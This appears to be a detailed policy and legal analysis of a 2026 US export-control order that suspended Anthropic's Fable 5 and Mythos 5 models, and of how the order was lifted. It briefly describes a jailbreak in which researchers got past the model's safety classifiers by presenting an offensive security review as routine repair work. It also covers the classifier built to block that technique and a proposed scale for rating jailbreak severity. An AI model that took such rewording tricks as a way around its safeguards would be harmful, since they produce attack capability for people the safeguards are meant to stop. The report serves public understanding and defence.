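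Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Moussouris acknowledged that most of them had not read Amazon's report. They can speak with authority about what other models already do in their daily work, but their signatures are weak evidence about what Amazon found. CyberScoop quotes researchers who called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good."

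The administration disagreed on that point. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. The official's claim was about the model behind Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Anthropic tested the particular results in Amazon's report. Both could be right, because weaker models can find the easy flaws in the report, but the same rewording might persuade Fable 5 to find much harder ones that they would miss. Testing that would mean using Amazon's technique on harder code and comparing the models again. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published results cover only the vulnerabilities Amazon reported.

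### What the government has shown

The public evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic and Moussouris. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and officials have published neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's assessment of it.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the danger of the model spreading. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments have a say in ordinary license applications.

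Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with the timing. Anthropic was partnered with CAISI to test models before release, and the government had raised no objection to Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, it considered the model an urgent threat. If the government's own evaluation changed its position, that evaluation was either very quick or relied heavily on what Amazon had sent. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own findings would be better evidence than either side's summary of them.

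### The fear of Chinese access

Some reports trace the order to a concern that predates Fable 5. In the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many overseas, that would get an earlier Mythos model for defensive work. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it to China.

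The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this case, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the telecommunications firm when the government asked, without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti cites a person familiar with the matter who said suspicions of access by a China-linked group were one reason for the order. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in discussions of the jailbreak and the export controls.

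Fear of Chinese access fits the text of the letter better than the jailbreak does. The letter is about foreign recipients and foreign military intelligence, and a foreign company that already had Mythos did not need a jailbreak. But the letter may focus on those subjects only because export law gives officials few other reasons to cite. Both concerns may also have contributed to the order, with the Korean case making officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances about Fable 5. A person close to the administration gave AI News roughly this account.

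Some people suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute because of the order's timing. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were driving the government's actions. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, publicly supported the order and wrote that some things matter more than "pre-IPO valuation," a jab at Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Sacks denied any connection. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the order, though the dispute had made some officials trust the company less.

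### Customers, defenders and foreign staff

The shutdown was an annoyance for ordinary subscribers. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. It created more work for companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every program that might call either model, including programs that switch automatically to the newest version, and to check their contracts and data rules before sending the work to another model.

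Security teams lost more, because no publicly available substitute for Mythos 5 allowed as much security work. On June 2, ten days before the order, Anthropic had added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. The project's South Korean members included Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK Hynix and the government's internet security agency. President Trump refused a British request for an exemption, Gizmodo reported.

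Some researchers feared longer-lasting damage. A developer that can lose its best model because the model helps to find and repair flaws may remove that ability from the next one. Defenders would then lose a tool they already use, while attackers could turn to foreign models that American export controls do not reach. This argument depends on how developers interpret the order, since a company that thought Anthropic's mistake was refusing to pause might keep the ability and respond to the government faster.

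Employers in the United States have to check the immigration status of the people they hire, so Anthropic could tell which of its employees were foreign, though it could not do the same for subscribers. Turning off the public service could not solve the problem for employees, because some of them work directly with the models. There is much less legal doubt about applying the order to people who handle the weights than about applying it to someone typing questions into a website.

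Many of Anthropic's staff were born abroad. Reuters named three prominent examples, co-founder Chris Olah, researcher Andrej Karpathy and philosopher Amanda Askell, but could not establish their citizenship. Their birthplace alone would not show whether the order applied to them. Anthropic declined to say whether foreign-born employees would lose access, so the effect on its research is unknown.

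### Whether other developers received letters

Public reports describe no similar letter to OpenAI, Google or any other developer. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had sent one or intended to. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no other developer received one, but it isn't proof, because "is informed" letters are confidential. This one became public because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. A letter that forced a popular model offline would be hard to hide, but one that quietly delayed a release could go unreported much more easily.

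Officials made clear that other companies should expect the same treatment. One told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime," which the June 2 executive order had avoided creating. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

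## Is a foreigner's use of a hosted AI model an export?

A foreigner's use of a hosted AI model is probably not an export under the rules BIS had published by June 2026. Giving that person the model's weights very probably is an export, and sending them a particular answer can be one if the answer contains controlled technology. The June order treated access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as if Anthropic were handing over the models themselves.

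### The two authorities in the letter

Lutnick's letter relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the EAR. Each allows the department to require a license by writing to a single company, but each also has conditions that are hard to reconcile with a worldwide order.

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The president and several departments identify these technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The commerce secretary then controls the identified technologies and may use interim measures, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export."

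The word "interim" helps the government, because Congress evidently expected the department to act before writing a full regulation. But the interim measures apply only to technology identified through the process, so § 4817 gave the order little support if the department had not followed that process for these models. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked whether the department had followed it and, if not, why the department thought it could skip it.

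Section 744.22 requires no such process. It covers "any item subject to the EAR," which includes nearly everything physically in the United States, so BIS can apply it to a product that is on no control list. BIS can require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military intelligence organization in certain countries, or support certain military work for such an organization. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists those countries as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few under the strictest American embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. The organizations include Russia's GRU and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

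The risk is plausible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for claiming it, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government's best defense of the order's breadth is that a hosted account has no fixed destination. A Russian officer could sign up through a company in Cyprus, so a requirement that covered only Russia would be easy to evade. But the officer could evade the actual order in the same way by using a company in Delaware, because the order allowed Delaware companies to keep using both models. The regulation also refers to "specific exports", which makes it an odd basis for stopping all exports of the models.

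The choice of regulation also affected Anthropic's chances of getting a license. BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a "presumption of denial," which makes sense for a sale to the GRU but would make the license requirement nearly a ban for a customer such as a hospital in Toronto.

### How BIS had used "is informed" letters before

An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without publication or public comment. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters required licenses for dealings with specific customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and they often came before broader, public restrictions.

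A chip seller can usually comply with a letter of this kind because it knows what it is selling and to whom, and it can hold the chips while BIS considers an application. Anthropic had no shipment to hold, and it did not know the nationality of a very large number of its users.

Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export rules assume separate transfers of an identifiable item and are awkward to apply to a model anyone can query at any time. The law might treat the export as the weights, particular answers or access to the running model, and the case for control is different for each.

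### The weights

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, and a computer needs the weights to run the model. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export includes any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States." If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 to a company in Berlin, the company could run the model indefinitely with whatever safeguards it chose, and it would be hard to argue that the transfer was not an export.

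In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota and an editor at Lawfare, calls a model's weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. Harvard Law Review, which is otherwise much more skeptical of the order, agrees that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

Copying the weights to a server in another country to run the model there would probably also be an export. BIS has an exception for technology that stays encrypted from end to end, which lets companies store data abroad. But a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the exception probably would not apply.

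There is more doubt about foreign employees in the United States. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, "but not object code." Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, while object code is the version a computer runs. Weights resemble object code in that they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. If a court treated them that way, Anthropic could give them to a French engineer in San Francisco without a license, but would still need one to send them to her in Paris.

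BIS has taken the opposite view. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). BIS listed these weights under 4E091 on its control list, where E stands for technology. The rule did not control the models themselves or their use.

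BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, but left the text in place. It deleted the weights entry only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not rely on it. Doing so would have been awkward, since the department had condemned the rule as a threat to American innovation.

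BIS could also have created a new entry. Mayer Brown points to a holding category, 0Y521, in which BIS could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Other developers would then have known whether their models needed a license.

A control that covered only the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not Fable 5's subscribers. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and would in the long run make it very difficult for American developers to hire talented people from abroad.

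### Particular answers

A hosted model's answers reach the user, even though its weights do not. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a company can release technology through "oral or written exchanges" with a foreign person, and a chatbot's reply could easily be a written exchange. It is harder to determine whether the reply contains controlled technology.

Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's replies arguably contain controlled information. The EAR cover equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks, so information necessary to develop or use those tools could itself be controlled. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) left room for this argument. It concluded that letting customers use programs online without downloading them is not an export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context."

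Suppose a user in Vietnam asks Fable 5 for a noodle recipe, then for an explanation of a software flaw described in a public database. Neither answer is likely to be controlled, because the recipe is unrelated to any controlled item and the explanation repeats published information. If the user then asks for working code that exploits an unreported flaw to break into a particular router, that code might well be controlled, and sending it to Vietnam would then be an export.

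An advisory opinion on cloud computing (BIS, 2009) would give Anthropic little support for arguing that the customer, not the provider, is responsible for what a cloud service produces. BIS decided that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce. But those customers brought their own programs and data, and the provider could not see what they were running. Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answer and monitors conversations for dangerous requests.

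A better objection is that the order did not single out dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not mention outputs or name the controlled items they might help someone develop, and that an answer does not exist until someone requests it. A license requirement covering only attack code would still have let the Vietnamese user get the recipe.

The department could argue that blocking every answer was a justified precaution because Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. That argument would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. It would be weak if the jailbreak was narrow and found known flaws, and much stronger if it was broad and produced new attack code.

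Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have meant to control only the models' offensive output, without claiming authority over AI models in general. If so, the order would be a less worrying precedent for other developers. But the letter's wording covers the models as a whole, and a company deciding whether to comply has to take that wording seriously.

### Access to the running model

The order mainly cut off access, and this is where the published rules support the government least. Under the definition BIS adopted in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a foreign person's inspection of an item is a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access." Someone could use Fable 5 extensively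 and learn a great deal about what it can do without seeing its weights.

BIS had treated cloud computing in much the same way. In 2009 it classified renting out computing power as a service outside the EAR, because the provider was not sending the user any "commodity, software, or technology." It added that the provider did not need to ask about a customer's nationality. The 2014 opinion applied the same reasoning to finished programs. The foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the result, just as a hosted AI model receives a prompt and returns a reply.

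The best argument for controlling access is that a foreign user can benefit from a model without possessing it. A hacker does not need the weights if he can use the model on Anthropic's server to write an attack. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* made a similar point about the 2014 opinion, that someone abroad who uses a program such as Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed on their own computer. If export controls are meant to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries, it makes little sense to block them from downloading a model but let them use it remotely.

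This is a good reason to change the law, but the existing definitions depend on what someone sends or reveals. BIS can depart from its advisory opinions, which address particular facts and were never intended as a complete set of rules for the cloud. None of them concerned a program that could find and exploit new software flaws. BIS has less freedom to depart from the definitions in the EAR, because it has to follow its own regulations until it amends them.

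The government might also cite a provision on "access information," such as a password or decryption key. Using such information to release controlled technology requires the same permission as exporting the technology. But a Claude password gives access to the service, not to the files that hold the weights, so using it does not release the weights.

#### Distillation

According to the Harvard Law Review, the government is likely to base its argument on distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If a foreign company can get much of the value of a model's weights through ordinary access, the government could argue that providing access is equivalent to releasing the weights.

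The essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled programmer can sometimes do, though the process is difficult and inefficient. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export.

The comparison is good for users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to transfers to foreign persons in the United States, and sending controlled object code to another country can still be an export. Distillation may also be more useful than the comparison suggests, since a rival can use it to train a capable model without recovering the original weights.

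Distillation, however, takes a very large number of queries. The risk of it would justify limits on bulk use, or checks on the customers behind the largest accounts, but it is a poor reason to require a license for ordinary uses such as asking Fable 5 to plan a holiday.

#### Services that help military intelligence

The department could also restrict Americans' activities, which did not depend on calling access an export. According to the 2009 opinion, an American company may need a license for a service if it knows the service will directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) broadened these restrictions to cover support for certain military intelligence organizations.

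This rule would have been a natural way to stop Anthropic from serving the GRU. It fits the danger that Lutnick described and avoids the problems with "export" and "release." But it covers only support for particular organizations and uses, so it offers no obvious basis for cutting off every foreigner.

### The exception for published software

Anthropic might also have had a defense because the EAR do not apply to published software. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" because the exception covers widely disseminated software. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5 when it went on sale.

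This defense is weaker than it looks because Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5, not a copy of it. It would also be awkward for the company to argue both that users never receive the model and that the public already has it. The exception would be even harder to apply to Mythos 5, which was available only to a small group of organizations.

The exception is more useful for individual answers. If Claude explains a software flaw that is already public, the explanation is hard to treat as controlled technology. The exception would therefore cover explanations of the known flaws in Amazon's report, but not necessarily new code written to exploit them.

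### Four people

The rules apply differently depending on a person's location and immigration status and on what Anthropic provides, as the following four examples show.

A Nigerian accountant with a green card lives in New York and uses Fable 5 at work. Her green card means she is not a "foreign person" under the export rules, so nothing Anthropic gives her in New York, even the model's weights, would be a deemed export. She lost access in June only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

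A Canadian developer in Calgary connects Fable 5 to an app for booking campsites. Because he is outside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic sends a controlled item across the border. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Its answers cross the border, but code for a booking app is unlikely to be controlled technology. Anthropic would therefore need a license only if access itself is an export. Even then, Canada is not one of the countries in § 744.22, so the government would have to argue that the model might reach a hostile military through him or others like him.

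The government has its best case when a foreign employee handles the model's weights. Giving the weights of Mythos 5 to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, is probably a deemed export to France. Anthropic could reply that weights are object code, or that letting her work on them creates no serious risk of helping a hostile military. The risk argument would be harder to make for a Chinese engineer, since § 744.22 covers China. But the department would still need to find an unacceptable risk that the weights would reach a military intelligence organization, and the engineer's nationality alone does not establish that. A foreign salesperson at Anthropic who only chats with the model is in much the same position as an ordinary user.

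If an Indian student in Boston asks Fable 5 for help with a history essay, Anthropic sends nothing abroad, so the government has to show that the company releases technology or source code to her. Chatting with the model does not reveal its technology or source code, and a history essay is not controlled technology. If she persuaded the model to write controlled attack code, that answer might be a deemed export to India, but this would not justify requiring a license for the essay. The government's case is weakest for use like hers. Harvard Law Review concludes that if access is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

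### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the vote was 369 to 22. An earlier version had passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate.

The text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item located elsewhere. The definition applies only if the commerce secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If the secretary made that finding about Fable 5, the definition would cover both the developer in Calgary and the student in Boston. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which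 kinds of access need a license.

The bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover remote access. Representative Mike Lawler, its sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items." Representative Bill Huizenga said that if "you can't buy" American technology, "you shouldn't be able to rent it either." *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, says more cautiously that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access.

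Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority in June. The bill is reasonable evidence of how lawmakers and officials understood the law, but it does not prove that BIS lacked the authority. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 cannot determine what Congress meant in 2018. The debate was also mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips, not about people using chatbots.

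The bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee in March, and Mayer Brown described it as pending at the end of June. The Senate's version, S. 3519, is narrower in some ways, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by a think tank that supports closing the gap, recommends expanding its definition of cloud infrastructure. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate text specifically mentions remote access used to train AI models that can carry out offensive cyber operations. Training a model on rented chips is different from querying a model someone else has trained, so the final wording would matter a great deal to companies like Anthropic.

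### The November rule on chips

In November 2026 BIS dealt with part of the problem through its chip controls. Chinese companies that could not import the most advanced AI chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to send such chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

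The requirement also applies when a data center takes on these customers after the chips have arrived. The threshold is an aggregate score of 12 million on BIS's measure of processing performance, and linked data centers may have to combine their totals. Operators that were already above it have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue.

Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents thousands of chips to a company in Shenzhen. BIS requires a license for moving the chips to Malaysia or putting them to this new use there, but it does not treat each login from Shenzhen as an export. The export is still a transfer of something physical, so BIS does not have to answer the question that the June order raised about hosted models.

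BIS's focus on the chips is modest evidence that it doubts whether remote use is an export, since it might have licensed the use directly if it were confident that it could. But BIS had other reasons to focus on the chips, since it already controls them and many of the data centers belong to foreign companies. Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements, which suggests that the agency is still willing to push the limits of its authority.

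### Why sanctions law fits no better

The government could have considered the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most American sanctions under this law. Sanctions can cover services, as those on Russia do, and do not require a "release" of technology.

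Harvard Law Review explains why this route would still have been difficult. An emergency declared in 2019 covers threats to American information and communications technology, but it mainly concerns imports from foreign adversaries and requires officials to decide who those are. The Canadian developer would be hard to describe as one. The sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department used to act within hours.

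Another limit in IEEPA, the Berman Amendment, bars the president from using the statute to restrict the exchange of "informational materials," such as books and films. Claude's answers arguably qualify too, since most are text that people read, though working attack code looks more like a tool than a book. An Anthropic customer raised this argument in a lawsuit against the June order.

Section 4817, one of the authorities Lutnick cited, forbids the commerce secretary to use it to control technology "described in section 1702(b)," the part of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. For that authority, the essay is not quite right to describe the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. If the amendment protects Claude's answers, the government would also have trouble using § 4817 to restrict them. It would have to rely more heavily on § 744.22, which has no such exception in its text but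 is limited to the danger from military intelligence.

### How plausible was the order?

Rozenshtein's view is closer to the Harvard Law Review's than their conclusions suggest. He called the legal authority "plausible" on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He was judging the law that the department had most likely used, partly by comparison with the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He found a strong argument for controlling the model's weights and a possible one for controlling some of its answers, but he thought it "far from clear" that remote use was an export.

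The Harvard essay draws on the letter itself, which Rozenshtein had not seen. Its main doubts are about access, which he also questioned, and it accepts that the weights are probably controlled technology. It adds objections based on the letter, especially that a worldwide ban does not match a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries.

"Plausible" would therefore be a fair description of an order that kept foreign employees away from the weights or stopped Anthropic from sending new attack code abroad. It is too generous for the order Lutnick sent, because that order also covered the student's history essay.

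*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, defends the government's approach more strongly, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous transfer should stop it first and settle the technical facts later. This is sensible when the transfer is clearly an export, because nobody can recall the weights or the attack code once a foreign government has them. It helps less when the dispute is about whether any transfer has taken place. A court might defer to the department's judgment about the danger, but it would have less reason to defer on what "release" means, especially after BIS had spent years telling cloud companies something different.

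The department first relaxed its restrictions where its legal case was stronger. Axios reported that on June 26 the department dropped the license requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees to access Mythos 5, even though they included the people most likely to handle the model's weights. The letter did not address Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown, so the Indian student's use of that model for a history essay still required a license.

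## How was the export order lifted?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June order with two more letters to Anthropic. On June 26 he let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 without a license, and on June 30 he dropped the license requirement for both models. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained Fable 5's safeguards to block the technique in Amazon's report, and it promised to share more with the government. A customer sued to overturn the order but withdrew the case once the models were available again, so no court decided whether the order was legal.

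### The list of June 26

Anthropic and the government held intense daily talks after the order took effect, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick addressed both letters to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, rather than to Dario Amodei, whom officials had criticized in public.

In the first letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He exempted those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement. The list of partners had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026) in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. It included government agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*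 (2026). Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

Many of the organizations listed in the annex were American. The June order had never required a license for an American company whose users were all citizens or permanent residents, so these organizations legally needed the exemption only for their foreign staff. In practice, the annex worked as a list of approved customers. Anthropic told Axios that it was restoring Mythos 5 to "the approved set of providers," and it did not restore the model for American organizations that were not on the list.

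Foreign organizations had to wait longer for access. The UK's AI Security Institute had lost access while testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Neither side explained at the time what had persuaded the department. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," without elaborating. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what steps Anthropic had needed to take. The company announced its new safeguards four days later.

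### The withdrawal of June 30

Lutnick's second letter ended the license requirement for both models and every kind of transfer, including deemed exports. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, diversion means a product reaching someone the exporter was not supposed to supply. The withdrawal did not affect the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic.

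Lutnick also wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," although no law required its approval. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the executive order of June 2 had expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick listed three commitments that Anthropic had made:

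- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing its current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, also reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to these terms.

The promise to report malicious activity addresses diversion most directly. Anthropic can see how customers use Fable 5, so it may notice an account that appears to belong to a hostile military and warn the government. A new safeguard does much less to keep such a user from signing up, although it can limit what the user gets from the model.

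### The new classifier

The main change to Fable 5 was a classifier trained to recognize and block the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem Amazon found. It is much weaker evidence about Fable 5's safeguards in general, because it measures only one technique, and somebody may find another wording that the classifier does not recognize. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind the figure. The only public evidence about the safeguards as a whole is still Anthropic's summary of CAISI's tests.

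The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4.8 would handle some routine coding and debugging in its place in the near term, and said it would refine the classifiers over the following weeks. Before the order, fewer than 5% of sessions had switched to the older model, and Anthropic did not say how much the new classifier raised that share.

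The classifier settled the dispute without the two sides having to agree on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic still thought the work it was now blocking was probably harmless. But officials could point to a fix, and Anthropic could get its product back while still saying that the original safeguards had been strong.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic set out four further commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5*. It described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, since it had been doing pre-release testing of models with the government for nearly two years.

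When a model substantially advances the state of the art in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government partners early access to test the model and its safeguards before release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with the testers. The company did not say how long the testing would last or promise to hold back a model if the testers objected.

Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and hand over new safeguards for independent testing. It will also give officials its threat reports before publishing them.

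The company will set up research teams to work on priorities it shares with the government. It will also provide computing power for government testing, but it did not say how much.

**An industry standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start deploying defenses as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a program for outside researchers to submit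 jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work. It might score fairly high on the last question, because the researchers mainly had to present a security review as ordinary repair work. With a shared scale, Amodei and the officials on the June 12 calls could have argued about something more precise than whether the jailbreak was "narrow." Someone would still have had to test the technique on harder code. The companies drafting the scale also have a commercial interest in the scores.

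### Which promises were binding

While the license requirement was in force, Anthropic risked civil and criminal penalties for violating it. None of the company's later promises carries a published penalty of that kind, but Lutnick wrote that the department might reconsider the requirement if Anthropic broke the three commitments in the June 30 letter.

| Measure | Who set it | What could happen if Anthropic ignored it |
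|---|---|---|
| License requirement, until June 30 | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Three commitments in the June 30 letter | Commerce Department and Anthropic, in negotiations | The department might bring back the license requirement |
| New classifier | Anthropic, working with the government | No published penalty, but the department might consider the models riskier |
| Four commitments in Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic | No published penalty, though some overlap with the letter |

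The overlap makes "voluntary" a slightly misleading word for the company's own list. For example, if Anthropic stopped telling officials about serious misuse, it would break a promise in its announcement and probably one in the letter too. If it gave government researchers less computing power than they hoped for, the department would find it harder to call that a breach. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments have not been disclosed, so there may be further promises the public does not know about.

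Five Democratic senators asked about arrangements like this in an August 3 letter, writing that the department and Anthropic had negotiated "outside of public view" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked what legal authority officials rely on when they ask a company to change its model, particularly if officials raise the possibility of export controls should it refuse. They also asked how officials record such requests. Their concern is reasonable, because if a company changes its model to avoid an order, a court may have no order to review.

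### How the models came back

Anthropic made Fable 5 available again to users worldwide on July 1. It returned first on the company's own website and programming tools, and Anthropic said the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 through July 7. After that, they had to buy credits to use it.

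| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | On general sale | Selected Project Glasswing members |
| June 12 to 26 | Offline for all customers | Offline for all customers |
| June 26 to 30 | Offline for all customers | Returning to organizations on the June 26 list |
| From July 1 | Available worldwide, starting with Anthropic's own services | Available to a set of US organizations, with talks continuing about other partners |

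Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 more slowly than the law allowed. From June 30, it no longer needed a license to supply the model to anyone, including foreign members of Project Glasswing, but it announced that day that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad. On July 1 it said access to both models was "now restored," but did not say which Mythos 5 partners had regained access.

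Some of this caution predated the order. Anthropic had always chosen the users of Mythos 5 carefully, and it had consulted the government about an earlier Mythos model. But the threat of a new order gave officials more influence over who could use Mythos 5 than in early June.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sued the federal government on June 23, while both models were offline. Its software is built on Anthropic's models and helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the federal trial court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

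The Canadian developers helped Legion's case considerably because the order covered them directly. The government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone, which the order did not require, but that argument would not have worked for the Canadians.

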